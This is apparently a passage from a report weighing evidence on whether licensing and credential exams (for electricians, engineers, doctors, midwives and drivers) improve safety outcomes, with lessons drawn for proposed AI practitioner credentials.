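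Hamilton compares a licence to a seat belt, which doesn't prevent every injury but gives a person the best chance. She also accepts that unlicensed engineers can be competent and that licensed ones make mistakes. But the comparison assumes that licensing reduces failures, which still needs to be shown. The evidence for seat belts is strong because researchers have compared belted and unbelted people in crashes, and nobody seems to have compared plans with and without a licensed engineer's seal in the same way.

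### Licensed electricians and their injuries

The closest statistical test covers electricians rather than engineers. Kleiner and Park (2014), in *Life, limbs, and licensing*, matched each American state's licensing rules to government records of injuries and deaths at work from 1992 to 2007, when the number of states that licensed electricians rose from 38 to 45. They looked for changes within each state over time, allowing for national trends and for injuries among construction labourers, whom states didn't license.

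They found no systematic effect of licensing on how often electricians were injured, how long they were off work or how many died. The estimates for injuries, each from a separate calculation except where the state licence also allows for local licensing, were:

| Requirement | Change in injuries per 100 electricians a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| State licence | 0.2 fewer | 2.0 fewer to 1.7 more |
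| Minimum age or education | 3.3 more | 0.8 to 5.9 more |
| Apprenticeship | 2.7 more | 0.6 to 4.9 more |
| Written exam | 1.2 more | 1.2 fewer to 3.6 more |
| Performance exam | 4.6 fewer | 2.7 to 6.4 fewer |

At face value, the estimates imply that training makes electricians less safe and a practical exam makes them much safer. Kleiner and Park suggest that licensing may increase injury reporting, which could explain the first result. The bigger problem is that the exam's estimated effect is larger than the injury rate. Their records contain about 140,000 injuries over 16 years, or roughly 8,800 a year, in an occupation with about 695,000 construction workers in 2008. That is between one and two injuries per 100 electricians a year, even after allowing for states missing from the survey, so an exam could not prevent 4.6 per 100.

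The result for performance exams has another weakness. Only Alabama and Arizona required one, and both did so throughout the period, so the estimate can't come from comparing injuries before and after the exam began. The apparent benefit disappeared when Kleiner and Park included all the requirements in one calculation. The death rate was higher where a performance exam applied, though that result was also weak.

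The finding of no effect is closer to an inconclusive result. The interval for the effect of a state licence runs from two fewer injuries per 100 electricians to nearly two more, which is consistent with anything from preventing most injuries to doubling them. Only three states went from no licensing at all to a state licence, and Massachusetts did so in the last year of the data.

The study also counted injuries to electricians, but licensing is usually meant to protect the people who live in the buildings they wire. An electrician could work carefully around live cables and still leave behind a fire hazard. For AI practitioners, harm to others matters far more than harm to themselves, since a faulty system rarely hurts the people who built it.

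Pay was easier to measure than safety. Kleiner and Park found that electricians earned about 12 per cent more under local licensing, and those in states with a written exam earned about 7 per cent more. Critics who see licensing as a way to control trade would expect pay to rise without a measurable gain in safety, but the safety data here were too poor to rule out a gain.

For engineers, only labour market results exist. Hur and colleagues scored each state's rules on the education, experience and exams they required, then compared engineers' pay and hours between 2001 and 2012. Engineers in the strictest states earned about 2 per cent more and worked about 1 per cent longer, but both differences became indistinguishable from zero after the researchers allowed for education, experience and differences between states. The researchers attribute this partly to the many unlicensed engineers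 who compete for the same work. The study doesn't measure accidents, so it is not evidence that licensing makes engineering safer or more dangerous.

### The argument over software engineers

In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers, which set off a dispute similar to the one over AI credentials. The two largest computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, took different sides. According to *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* (2002), they had worked together since 1993 to define software engineering as a profession, including a list of what its members should know. ACM ended this work in June 2000 and opposed licensing. The IEEE Computer Society later helped write a licensing exam.

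According to a student site at Stanford University (2010), ACM's main argument against licensing was that software engineers work on such different problems, in such different programming languages, that no reasonable exam could guarantee knowledge useful to all of them. A licence would then give the public a false sense of security, and too few people could pass an exam broad and strict enough to be meaningful.

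*Licensing Software Engineers in Canada* (Parnas, 2002) argues that the reasons for licensing other professions apply just as much to software development. Software now controls medical devices, factories and aircraft, and engineers use it to design other products whose safety depends on it.

Other professions partly answer ACM's objection about breadth. Medicine is an enormous field, yet studies of hospital doctors found that higher scores on broad medical exams are associated with slightly fewer deaths. Engineers' code of ethics forbids them to seal work outside their competence. Parnas shows that bad software can kill people, but not that licensing the people who write it would prevent those deaths. Medicine had settled, teachable knowledge to test, and ACM doubted that software did.

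The safety researchers John Knight and Nancy Leveson led an ACM task force on software that could endanger the public. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002) considered separately whether licensing would be practical, whether it would protect the public, and whether voluntary certification would be an alternative. Licensing could prove impractical or fail to protect the public, and Texas soon ran into the practical problem. Until 2006, the state let software engineers qualify on experience alone. From then until a software exam existed, they had to pass an exam in another branch of engineering, which would have shown little about their software.

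The IEEE Computer Society, IEEE-USA, NSPE and the Texas licensing board developed that exam, which NCEES first offered in 2013 and ran once a year. The column *Licensing professional software engineers* (2014) urged professional organisations to lead the debate on licensing. NCEES announced in 2018 that only 81 candidates had taken the exam in its first five sittings, and it ended the exam after April 2019.

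NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that 15 people took the software exam for the first time in April 2017, compared with 90 for architectural engineering and 317 for chemical engineering. Tim Miller, who ran the exams at NCEES, explained that few software graduates took even the first exam on the path to a licence, and that state boards weren't regulating software work, so nobody needed to qualify.

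The exam's failure doesn't settle whether ACM was right about safety. Employers may have found the exam uninformative, but they would also have ignored an excellent one if they could legally hire unlicensed people for less. Researchers couldn't have learned much from its 81 candidates either. At the sanction rate of the British doctors in Wakeford and colleagues' study, about one of them would have been sanctioned.

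### Certificates in security and programming

Voluntary certificates in security (such as CISSP) and programming are much more common than licences for software engineers, and they resemble the new AI credentials more closely than a PE licence does. Showing that these certificates make software safer requires comparing vulnerabilities in code by certified and uncertified programmers, or breaches at firms that employ more or fewer certified staff.

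Both counts can mislead. As with AI incidents, a better team may record more flaws because it looks harder. Attackers also prefer banks and large companies, which are the employers most likely to pay for certificates. A fair comparison would give certified and uncertified programmers the same task and have the same reviewers check the results for flaws without knowing who wrote them.

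## Is it the exam that makes the difference, or the person and the workplace?

The evidence points more to the person and the workplace than to the exam. Patients of higher-scoring doctors die slightly less often, but that could be true even if sitting an exam made nobody a better doctor. Few researchers have managed to test the effect of requiring an exam. When American internists had to recertify, their patients did no better on the measures researchers chose than the patients of exempt colleagues. The strongest evidence for licensing comes from American midwives a century ago. Licensing laws reduced deaths among mothers, but laws that included an exam reduced them no more than laws that required only basic instruction.

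### Rival explanations

An exam can make a service safer by getting candidates to learn something useful while they prepare, or by keeping out people who would have caused harm. Several other things can also produce a link between scores and outcomes.

General ability could be one reason that doctors with higher exam scores have healthier patients. A doctor who remembers well and reasons quickly will tend to do better both in exams and with patients. Archer and colleagues found that students with good results at medical school also do well in licensing exams. Training could matter too, since earlier results didn't explain all the differences in later scores, which suggests that some medical schools teach better than others. A well-taught doctor would have both a higher score and healthier patients.

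The employer is a third possible explanation, since high scorers on the American licensing exam get better jobs in better hospitals. High scorers may also have easier patients, for instance if they work in richer areas.

These explanations matter less to an employer than to a regulator. An employer choosing between two candidates wants the better doctor, whether or not the exam made them better. A regulator can also screen people with an exam that predicts performance without improving it, but only if the exam keeps weak candidates out. Archer and colleagues cite evidence that nearly everyone who takes the American licensing exam eventually passes. Wakeford and colleagues point out that the 2014 study of foreign-trained doctors implies a causal link without directly addressing causation.

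Each research design deals with some of these explanations and not others:

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing certified and uncertified people across many hospitals | Nothing by itself | Ability, training, employer and patients |
| Comparing high and low scorers within one hospital | The hospital's equipment, staffing and rules | Ability, training, and how the hospital assigns patients |
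| Adjusting for patients' age and illness | Differences that the records capture | Differences that the records miss |
| Comparing people who must take an exam with people exempt by date | Ability, training and the choice to take the exam, if the groups are otherwise alike | Other differences between the two age groups |
| Comparing states before and after a licensing law | Lasting differences between states, and national trends | Other reforms in the same state at the same time |

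Gray and colleagues' comparison within hospitals, for example, does not rule out ability as an explanation. Choosing at random who must take an exam would address every explanation in the table, but regulators can hardly let some doctors skip a licensing exam.

### What the reviews found

The General Medical Council commissioned Archer and colleagues' 2016 review while preparing a national licensing exam for British doctors. The reviewers searched for research published since 2005 on exams that doctors and other health workers must pass to practise, in countries about as developed as Britain. They included 73 papers, of which only 24 contained evidence about validity. The rest were opinion, description or debate.

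Of those 24 papers, 22 examined the exams' consequences or how scores relate to other measures. A few found that doctors with higher scores had better patient outcomes or fewer complaints. None showed that patients did better because a country had introduced an exam, and no country had tested an exam against a control group. The reviewers concluded that better doctors score higher on these exams, but not that the exams improve doctors.

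Swanson and Roberts, two supporters of national exams quoted in the review, call the exams' association with better care compelling and think it helps to justify using them more widely. Archer and colleagues reply that this supports assessing doctors in general. Britain already assessed its medical students through their universities, so the question was whether a national exam would add anything. They also worry that an exam might reassure the public without protecting it, and draw attention away from other parts of regulation.

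The review left out specialty exams, including the American board exams that provide much of the best evidence on scores. It also stopped at April 2015, before the larger studies of hospital deaths.

Studies since 2016 have made the correlation more convincing, especially for deaths in hospital, but they haven't shown that introducing an exam improves care. *The International Landscape of Medical Licensing Examinations* (Price, Lynn and colleagues, 2018) sorts exams by who has to take them and considers how that affects the supply of doctors. Lombardi et al. (2023) reviewed how well American licensing exams predict the performance of doctors in training, not whether requiring them improves it. *Impact of anesthetist licensing examination on quality of education in Ethiopia* describes strong evidence on the effects of national exams as very scarce.

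### Two analyses of the same Pennsylvania hospitals

Two teams analysed Pennsylvania hospital records from 2017 to 2019, linked to doctors' scores on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Both studied patients with heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease.

Norcini and colleagues (2023) analysed 196,881 hospital stays and found that each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score on the USMLE, the US medical licensing exam, was associated with 5.5 per cent lower odds of the patient dying in hospital. Higher scorers' patients also had shorter stays. The USMLE programme announced that the study "strengthens the evidence that USMLE assesses competencies essential to patient care". The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024) disputes this at length.

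Abulela and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2025 with a multilevel model, which estimates how much outcomes vary between doctors and between hospitals. They kept one stay per patient, which left 150,907 patients treated by 1,744 doctors in 170 hospitals. Of these patients, 4,021 (2.7 per cent) died. Each additional standard deviation in exam score was associated with an odds ratio for death of 0.94 (interval 0.89 to 0.99), or about 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

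The two results are nearly identical, but they come from the same records, so neither independently confirms the other. Their agreement shows that the finding doesn't depend on the choice of statistical method, but we can't tell from it whether the same link exists in another state.

The multilevel model doesn't fully remove the hospital's effect either. It gives each hospital its own underlying death rate, but it treats those rates as unrelated to the scores of the doctors who work there. If better hospitals hire higher scorers, the exam's estimated effect may include some of the hospitals' advantage. Comparing doctors only with others at the same hospital avoids this problem.

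Abulela and colleagues also tested whether specialty board certification predicted patient deaths. They estimated that patients of certified doctors had roughly 13 per cent lower odds of death, about twice the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation higher score. The estimate wasn't statistically significant, so they dropped certification from the final model, but that doesn't show that certification makes no difference.

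Another result shows why a factor shouldn't become a requirement just because it predicts better outcomes. Patients of doctors who trained abroad had 17 per cent lower odds of death than patients of American graduates (interval 8 to 26 per cent). That difference was about three times as large as the one associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in exam score. It isn't a reason to make American students train abroad, because foreign graduates have to meet extra requirements to work in the United States, and those who succeed are probably unusually able or determined. High exam scores could reflect similar qualities.

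### How much could any exam explain?

Abulela and colleagues attributed 5 per cent of the variation in deaths to doctors and 12 per cent to hospitals, measuring variation in the logarithm of the odds of death. On that scale, statisticians conventionally set the variance among one doctor's patients at 3.29, and Abulela and colleagues reported variances of 0.48 between hospitals and 0.19 between doctors. The exam's share is based on its coefficient of −0.06 per standard deviation, which gives a variance of 0.06 squared, or 0.0036.

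| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and chance | 3.29 | 83% |
| Hospitals | 0.48 | 12% |
| Doctors | 0.19 | 5% |
| Exam score (part of the doctors' share) | 0.0036 | 0.1% |

Even an exam that ranked doctors perfectly by patient survival could explain at most the 5 per cent of variation in survival that lies between doctors. The actual exam explained about 2 per cent of that share (0.0036 divided by 0.19), and the interval around the estimate runs from almost nothing to about 7 per cent. Range restriction may make this an underestimate, but probably only a small one, because so few candidates never pass.

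Doctors can differ a lot and still account for only 5 per cent of the variation, because most of it comes from how ill patients are, and from luck. The standard deviation between doctors is the square root of 0.19, or 0.44, so the patients of a doctor one standard deviation better than average have about 35 per cent lower odds of death. At the Pennsylvania death rate, that would be about 17 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 27. The licensing exam accounted for 6 of those 35 percentage points.

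An exam that captured the whole difference between doctors would therefore be extremely valuable, but such an exam is unlikely to exist. Some of the 5 per cent may come from things other than the doctors' abilities, such as how tired they were, how many patients they had, which nurses worked with them and differences in illness that the records missed. Adjusting for the patients' recorded age and illness barely changed the variance attributed to doctors, which makes unrecorded illness a somewhat less likely explanation.

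### Doctors who had to recertify and doctors who didn't

A change in the American Board of Internal Medicine's rules provides one of the few tests of a certification requirement's effect. Until 1990 the board certified doctors for life. Doctors who certified later had to renew every ten years, which included passing another exam. Whether the requirement applied therefore depended on when a doctor certified and had little to do with ability or ambition.

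*Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014) compared 956 general internists who certified in 1991 and had to renew in 2001 with 974 who certified in 1989 and were exempt. It followed 84,215 Medicare patients whom the first group treated in 2001 and 69,830 whom the exempt group treated that year. The outcome was hospital stays that good care outside hospital might have prevented.

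| Measure, per year | Doctors who had to renew | Exempt doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable stays per 1,000 patients, 1999–2000 | 37.9 | 37.0 |
| Preventable stays per 1,000 patients, 2002–2005 | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Cost per patient, 1999–2000 | $5,157 | $5,133 |
| Cost per patient, 2002–2005 | $7,633 | $7,793 |

Preventable stays rose steeply in both groups, probably because the same patients were getting older. After adjustment, the rise differed by 0.1 stays per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 1.7 fewer to 1.9 more, which rules out a reduction of more than about 3 per cent. Costs per patient grew by $167 less, about 2.5 per cent of the average, among doctors who had to renew. These doctors may have ordered fewer unnecessary tests, as higher-scoring internists did in a later study, or their patients may have gone without something useful.

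This is better evidence about the effect of an exam requirement than any comparison of scores, but the requirement was mild. All the doctors had already passed the original exam, and those who failed to renew could usually keep practising. The rule therefore excluded few people, and any benefit had to come mainly from learning. According to ABIM, 79 per cent of doctors with expiring certificates took part (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues, 2013, *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*).

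By contrast, fewer than 1 per cent of the exempt doctors, who held lifetime certificates, joined the programme voluntarily. In 2012 only six of the 26 ABIM board members with lifetime certificates had recertified in general internal medicine. This suggests that many leaders of the profession didn't expect to need recertification, though it doesn't show whether recertification helps patients.

The same issue of the journal JAMA carried a smaller study by Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*. It compared 71 internists who had to renew their certification with 34 who didn't, at four Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. The doctors cared for 68,213 patients. The study found no significant difference between the two groups on any of ten measures of good care, such as whether patients with diabetes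 had their blood pressure under control.

Some of those results are too imprecise to mean much. For one drug given after a heart attack, the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.57 to 1.9, so either group could have done much better. The interval for bowel cancer screening was narrower, at 0.89 to 1.01. Age also complicates the comparison, because every doctor with a lifetime certificate had qualified before every doctor without one. The adjustment for years since certification therefore had to separate the effect of time from the effect of certificate type, though the two nearly always go together. This is much less of a problem in the 2014 comparison of doctors certified two years apart.

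*Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status* studied 1,260 internists who certified in 1991 and compared those who had kept their certification 20 years later with those who hadn't. The doctors chose whether to keep it, so this comparison brings back the selection effect that the exemption by date had removed.

### Midwives and mothers, 1900 to 1940

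American midwives offer the best evidence that licensing can save lives. In the early twentieth century, midwives without formal training attended many births at home. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen cities and towns began to require licences. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared deaths from pregnancy and childbirth before and after these laws, using states without a new law to account for national trends.

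Licensing midwives reduced deaths among mothers by 7 to 8 per cent. The direct estimate was about 44 fewer deaths per 100,000 births, against an average of 648. Midwives attended roughly 40 per cent of births before the First World War. If the whole benefit went to mothers who had a midwife, their death rate fell by about 18 per cent.

The researchers tested several other explanations. Deaths weren't already falling faster in states about to pass a law. The estimate hardly changed when they accounted for water and milk quality, the number of doctors, and separate trends in each state. If hygiene had been improving generally in these states, other deaths from infection should have fallen too, but licensing had no clear link with deaths from tetanus or from blood poisoning unrelated to childbirth. The effect was larger in states with larger Black populations, where more mothers relied on midwives,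 and in cities, where officials enforced the laws more strictly.

Laws differed in what they required, so Anderson and colleagues could also look at the exam separately. They had deaths from before and after the law for 18 states:

| Requirement | States | Estimated change in deaths among mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction from a nurse or health officer was enough | 8 | 5% fewer |
| Exam | 5 | 5% fewer |
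| Graduation from a midwifery school | 5 | 13% fewer |

The exam states did no better than states that required only basic instruction, but the comparison is imprecise. The interval for the difference runs from about 7 per cent fewer deaths in exam states to 8 per cent more, so an exam could have added as much benefit as the basic law. The larger fall in deaths in states that required a school could also be due to chance.

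The laws may have succeeded because the most useful lessons were simple. Infection during or after birth caused 38 per cent of the deaths, and instructors taught midwives to keep clean, avoid interfering in a normal birth and call a doctor when something went wrong. Wisconsin's exam had 12 questions, including how to tell whether a baby was in the normal position. A midwife might learn that while preparing for the exam, but she could also learn it from a county nurse.

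A more demanding credential didn't guarantee safer care either. Most states licensed doctors by 1900, yet studies from the time found that mothers attended by doctors died at higher rates than those attended by trained midwives. Doctors overused forceps and carried infections from their other patients. They probably also attended more of the difficult births, so the comparison may be unfair to them.

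Anderson and colleagues chose midwives because one person was responsible for a birth, and nobody had regulated midwifery before. Modern patients see many specialists who already hold licences, so a new licensing rule changes less. Kiser studied American births from 1989 to 2021, a period when some states began to license midwives who weren't nurses. Home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. Unlike the early laws, which restricted who could practise, these laws gave mothers more choice of midwife. Outside health care, the study of licensed electricians found no systematic effect of licensing on injuries, though its data were weak.

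### Certifying the organisation

If hospitals account for more of the variation in deaths than doctors do, regulators might do better to examine hospitals instead. In the Pennsylvania data, a patient's odds of dying were about twice as high in a hospital one standard deviation worse than average, and about one and a half times as high with a doctor one standard deviation worse than average. Some of that gap may reflect sicker patients, but hospitals also differ in staffing, equipment and access to specialists, none of which a doctor's exam can change.

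The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced standard performance measures in July 2002. In a study of what followed, described by Buscemi and colleagues, the share of heart attack patients who got aspirin on admission rose from 78 to 93 per cent over two years, and the improvement came from the hospitals that had started lowest. Buscemi and colleagues note that no study of doctors' board certification in their review found an effect that large.

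The comparison is suggestive, but the aspirin study had no control group, and aspirin use was already rising. In the mid-1990s only about half of heart attack patients got it on admission. The weakest hospitals might have caught up anyway, or started to record aspirin more carefully once it was being measured. Giving aspirin is also a treatment step, not a safety outcome. The Joint Commission's measures did have an advantage over an exam, because they tracked what hospitals did for patients every quarter.

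Accreditors also inspect the programmes that train doctors. *Effective accreditation in postgraduate medical education* reports that accreditors hardly ever use educational outcomes to judge whether their work has an effect, apart from graduates' results on certification exams. The evidence is therefore partly circular, because a programme counts as good when its graduates pass an exam that is itself justified by a modest link with patient care.

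Outside medicine, companies can adopt a safety-management system, a set of routines for finding hazards, assigning responsibility, reviewing changes and learning from accidents. External auditors can then check the company against a published standard. An audit might have caught the incomplete plan reviews before the Merrimack Valley gas explosions. But an auditor who checked only for a review procedure would have found one, and the signatures, at Columbia Gas.

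Organisational certificates also have a selection effect. Well-run companies pass audits more easily and are more likely to volunteer for them, so certified companies may have fewer accidents even if the audit changed nothing. Comparisons between AI companies with and without certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, will have the same problem.

### What carries over to AI teams

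Nearly the same rival explanations apply to AI credentials. A company that pays for its staff to get one probably also pays for testing and monitoring, so its systems may cause less harm for reasons unrelated to the exam. Certified teams may also have easier products, just as certified doctors may have easier patients. A certified team that builds a tool for summarising meetings will probably cause less harm than an uncertified team whose system helps to triage patients. Comparing teams with similar products within one company would remove some of these differences, but not differences in the ability or conscientiousness of the people who chose to certify.

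The workplace probably matters in AI too, since an AI team depends on other people's decisions about training data, access, release dates and who can switch the system off. The 5 per cent figure for doctors can't be applied to AI, because nobody has done a similar calculation for AI systems.

Outcomes will be harder to count for AI teams than for doctors. The doctors in the Pennsylvania study had about 87 patients each, and each patient's death was a separate event. An AI team may release a single system to a million people, and one fault in it can affect all of them. Those million people may provide little more information about the team's competence than one patient does about a doctor's.

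The midwife laws are a better model for small deployments than for large ones. A frontier lab has many specialists working on each model, much like a modern hospital, so one more credential would probably change little. But a small firm may have one employee who connects an AI agent to its customer records and payments, with nobody to check the work. That employee is more like a midwife at a home birth. A few basic lessons, such as limiting what the agent can do and knowing when to call an expert, might prevent much harm. The midwife evidence suggests that a short course could teach these lessons without an exam, provided the field already knows which precautions work, as medicine did with hand-washing.

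## Do practical exams predict better than written ones?

Practical exams don't reliably predict better overall than written ones, although a hands-on test is the obvious alternative to multiple-choice questions for AI credentials. Practical exams can pick up things that written exams miss, especially how a doctor treats people. But in the most detailed comparison, of Canadian doctors, a written exam on clinical decisions predicted complaints at least as well as observing candidates at work did.

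### One emergency, five formats

A severe allergic reaction needs a quick injection of adrenaline. An exam could test this in several ways:

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Recall question | Which drug is the first treatment for a severe allergic reaction? |
| Scenario question | A patient turns pale and wheezes minutes after a dose of penicillin, and the candidate picks the first step from four options. |
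| Oral exam | An examiner describes the patient, asks for a plan, then adds that the first injection hasn't worked. |
| Simulated-patient station | An actor plays a patient who is afraid of the injection, and an examiner marks how the candidate responds. |
| Simulator | A mannequin's blood pressure keeps falling until the candidate gives the right dose. |

Medical educators often rank these formats on Miller's pyramid, whose lower three levels are "knows", "knows how" and "shows how". The top level is what the person does at work, which no exam tests. A format higher up looks more like the job, but it takes longer and so covers fewer topics. To find out whether the resemblance improves prediction, researchers need people who took more than one format and then went into practice.

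### Canadian doctors and complaints

In the early 1990s, Canada began requiring a clinical skills exam for a medical licence, in addition to its written exam. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed the 3,424 doctors who took the new exam between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, regulators had upheld 696 complaints against them, or about 3 per 100 doctors a year.

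The table shows how many more complaints doctors with scores two standard deviations lower received, after allowing for sex, specialty, province and country of training. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly consistent scores.

| Part of the exams | What candidates did | Extra complaints | 95% interval | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written: multiple choice | Answered about 450 questions | 25% | 3 to 50% | 0.91 |
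| Written: clinical decisions | Worked through 36 to 40 short cases | 51% | 25 to 84% | 0.64 |
| Practical: communication | Talked to actors in 3 or 4 cases | 38% | 18 to 61% | 0.41 |
| Practical: history and examination | Questioned and examined actors | None | 17% fewer to 16% more | 0.66 |
| Practical: problem solving | Wrote short answers after seeing the actors | 2% | 12% fewer to 19% more | 0.54 |

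A low overall score on the written exam predicted 39 per cent more complaints, compared with 19 per cent more for a low overall score on the practical exam. Two of the three scores within the practical exam did not predict complaints.

Unlike ordinary exam questions, the written cases asked only about the steps where doctors tend to make mistakes that affect patients, and markers counted wrong additions as well as omissions. Tamblyn and colleagues think this choice of material explains why the written cases predicted complaints and the examination stations didn't, and they suggest choosing the stations' content the same way. If they are right, an exam's content matters more than whether anyone watches the candidate. The intervals for the written cases and the multiple-choice questions overlap, though, so chance could explain some of the difference.

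After allowing for scores on the written cases, a low communication score was still associated with 32 per cent more complaints. Most of the excess came from the quarter of doctors with the lowest communication scores, who had 4.3 complaints per 100 doctors a year, compared with 2.5 to 2.9 in the other three quarters. It is uncertain whether the score also helped predict complaints about the quality of care. This pattern would be expected if patients complain about rudeness and poor explanations, so the result is only partly about safety.

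The communication score may also predict complaints better than it appears to, because unreliable scores weaken the measured link. A standard correction divides the effect, on a logarithmic scale, by the square root of the score's reliability. This raises the figure for communication from 38 to about 65 per cent, and for the written cases from 51 to about 67. On that estimate, perfectly reliable measures of the two skills would predict complaints about equally well.

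### British clinical exams

Wakeford and colleagues compared written and clinical exams in the same British doctors. Trainee general practitioners take a written paper and a clinical exam in which they see 13 patients played by actors. When both results were analysed together, scoring one standard deviation higher was associated with 26 per cent lower odds of a sanction for the written paper and 43 per cent lower odds for the clinical exam. The clinical exam for hospital physicians also predicted sanctions better than the two written papers.

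Much of this advantage disappears in comparisons between similar doctors. Wakeford and colleagues also split the candidates into six groups by sex, ethnicity and where they qualified. Within these groups, sanctioned general practitioners scored on average 0.52 standard deviations below the others on the written paper and 0.53 below on the clinical exam. Among hospital physicians, the gap was slightly smaller on the clinical exam than on the written papers.

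The clinical exams probably looked like better predictors because the groups' average scores differed more on them. Men who had qualified abroad, for example, scored 0.8 standard deviations below average on the general practitioners' written paper and 1.2 below on the clinical exam, and regulators sanctioned them more often. The larger gap on the clinical exam could reflect real weaknesses in consultations, unfamiliarity with British habits, or bias among examiners, who can see and hear the candidates. A machine marks the written paper with no information about who wrote it.

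### Oral exams for anaesthetists

American anaesthetists who want board certification take a written exam and, if they pass, an oral exam on how they would manage particular patients. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Written and Oral Specialty*, followed 49,278 doctors who began training between 1971 and 2011. State medical boards took action against the licences of 2,142 of them.

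Compared with doctors who passed both exams at the first attempt, doctors who passed only the written exam had 3.5 times the rate of licence actions, and doctors who passed neither had 3.6 times the rate. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the oral exam tests something important that the written exam doesn't fully measure.

The result is weaker support for that conclusion than it first appears. Nobody could take the oral exam without passing the written one, so no group passed only the oral. The researchers also lacked comparable written scores, so they had to treat the written exam as pass or fail. An earlier study of internists, which they cite, did link higher written scores to fewer licence actions.

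Some of the doctors who passed only the written exam may never have taken the oral. Some might have dropped out because their careers were already going wrong, which could explain why they had no certificate. Addiction was the most common reason for the more serious licence actions, but the exam results stayed similar when the researchers excluded those cases. Illness or an early licence problem could still explain some of the link between exams and licence actions.

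Doctors with at least one unsatisfactory report in training also had about three times the risk of a licence action, even after allowing for exam results. In the ABIM study, however, supervisors' milestone ratings were not associated with patients' survival. Supervisors may be better at spotting the few trainees who are failing than at ranking everyone else.

*Association Between American Board of Surgery Initial Certification and Risk of Receiving* (2020) reports a similar pattern among American surgeons. Those who tried and failed to become certified received 2.5 severe licence actions per 1,000 surgeons a year, compared with 0.8 for certified surgeons. The rate was lower for those who got further through the sequence of exams. This could be because each exam detects something the earlier ones missed, but a long sequence also filters out people who struggle or give up, whatever the format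 of the exams.

The American Board of Anesthesiology paid for the study of anaesthetists and employs three of the people who worked on it. The board had an interest in showing that its expensive oral exam was worth keeping.

### What it costs to watch people work

Practical exams cost more per observation because they need examiners, rooms and often actors. British trainee general practitioners answer 200 written questions in a little over three hours, but see only 13 simulated patients in about three hours. With so few cases, a candidate who happens to get several familiar ones has a large advantage.

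The communication part of the Canadian exam has only three or four cases and a reliability of 0.41. At that reliability, only about 43 per cent of the candidates in the bottom quarter would land there again on an equivalent exam, compared with 25 per cent if scores were pure chance. The reliability figure doesn't separate inconsistency caused by examiners marking differently from inconsistency caused by candidates doing better with some patients than others.

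More cases would help with both. If an exam becomes *k* times as long, its reliability rises from *r* to *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Going from 3.5 cases to 12 makes the exam about 3.4 times as long, which raises its reliability from 0.41 to 3.4 × 0.41 / (1 + 2.4 × 0.41), or 0.70. Tamblyn and colleagues recommended having 10 to 14 cases before using the communication score to pass or fail candidates, and the Medical Council of Canada increased the number of cases.

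The United States added a clinical skills exam to its medical licensing in 2004. Opponents gathered 16,000 signatures to abolish it. Wakeford and colleagues report that the opponents' reasons included the exam's cost and the lack of evidence that it had improved patient safety or public trust. Its sponsors suspended it in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and announced in January 2021 that they would not bring it back. They cited changes in medical education, practice and technology, and said they would look for new ways to assess clinical skills.

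The exam may well have predicted complaints, since the Canadian one had a similar format. Researchers could test whether it also made patients safer by comparing doctors who qualified shortly before and after the exam ended, though the pandemic disrupted the later group's training.

### Hazard perception tests for drivers

Computers can run some tests of performance cheaply. In Britain's hazard perception test, learner drivers watch clips of traffic and respond as soon as they see a danger developing. Britain introduced the test partway through the Department for Transport's *Cohort II*, a six-year survey that began with 42,851 learners, so researchers could compare drivers who qualified with and without it. Such evidence on the effect of requiring a test is rare.

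Raftery and Wundersitz (2026), in *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests*, report that drivers who had passed the test had 3 per cent fewer crashes in their first year. They count only crashes for which the driver accepted some blame, and exclude those during low-speed manoeuvres. *Hazard Perception in Driving*, a review in a psychology journal, gives a reduction of 11.3 per cent for all crashes on public roads except those at low speed. The two figures may cover different sets of crashes. Either would be a worthwhile gain from a short computer test, but drivers reported their own crashes, and only about half of those who received the first questionnaire returned it.

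Australian studies link results on similar tests to later crashes. In New South Wales, researchers matched official records for 20,822 young drivers. Drivers who had failed at least twice before passing had 1.8 times the crash risk of those who passed on their first attempt (interval 1.3 to 2.6). The increase was clear among men but not among women.

*Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash* (Horswill, Hill and Wetton) found that Queensland drivers who failed the test were 25 per cent more likely to crash in the following year (interval 6 to 48 per cent). But the researchers chose the pass mark that best separated drivers who crashed from those who didn't, so a mark fixed in advance would probably do worse. A Californian study found no link between scores and police-reported crashes.

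The same Californian study shows that training can raise scores without making people safer. Young drivers who took a 40-minute course did better on a hazard test afterwards, but their overall crash rate over the next year was no lower than untrained drivers'. Trained men crashed less often than untrained men, while trained women crashed slightly more often than untrained women, though the difference among women could be chance.

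In *Driver2020*, a British randomised trial, Weekley, Helman and colleagues (2024) offered learner drivers online hazard training and found no difference in collisions between the 769 drivers who received the offer and the 925 who did not. Those who used the training needed fewer attempts at the theory test, 1.19 on average against 1.37. Weekley and colleagues write that they also broke the speed limit less often, but the printed figures show them breaking it more often (14.3 against 11.4, where 100 means all the time). Few learners used the training much, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of offering it than of completing it.

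Raftery and Wundersitz warn that sending people who fail the test to such training could backfire. Failing keeps a weak driver from driving alone for longer, and training may shorten that delay without improving the driver.

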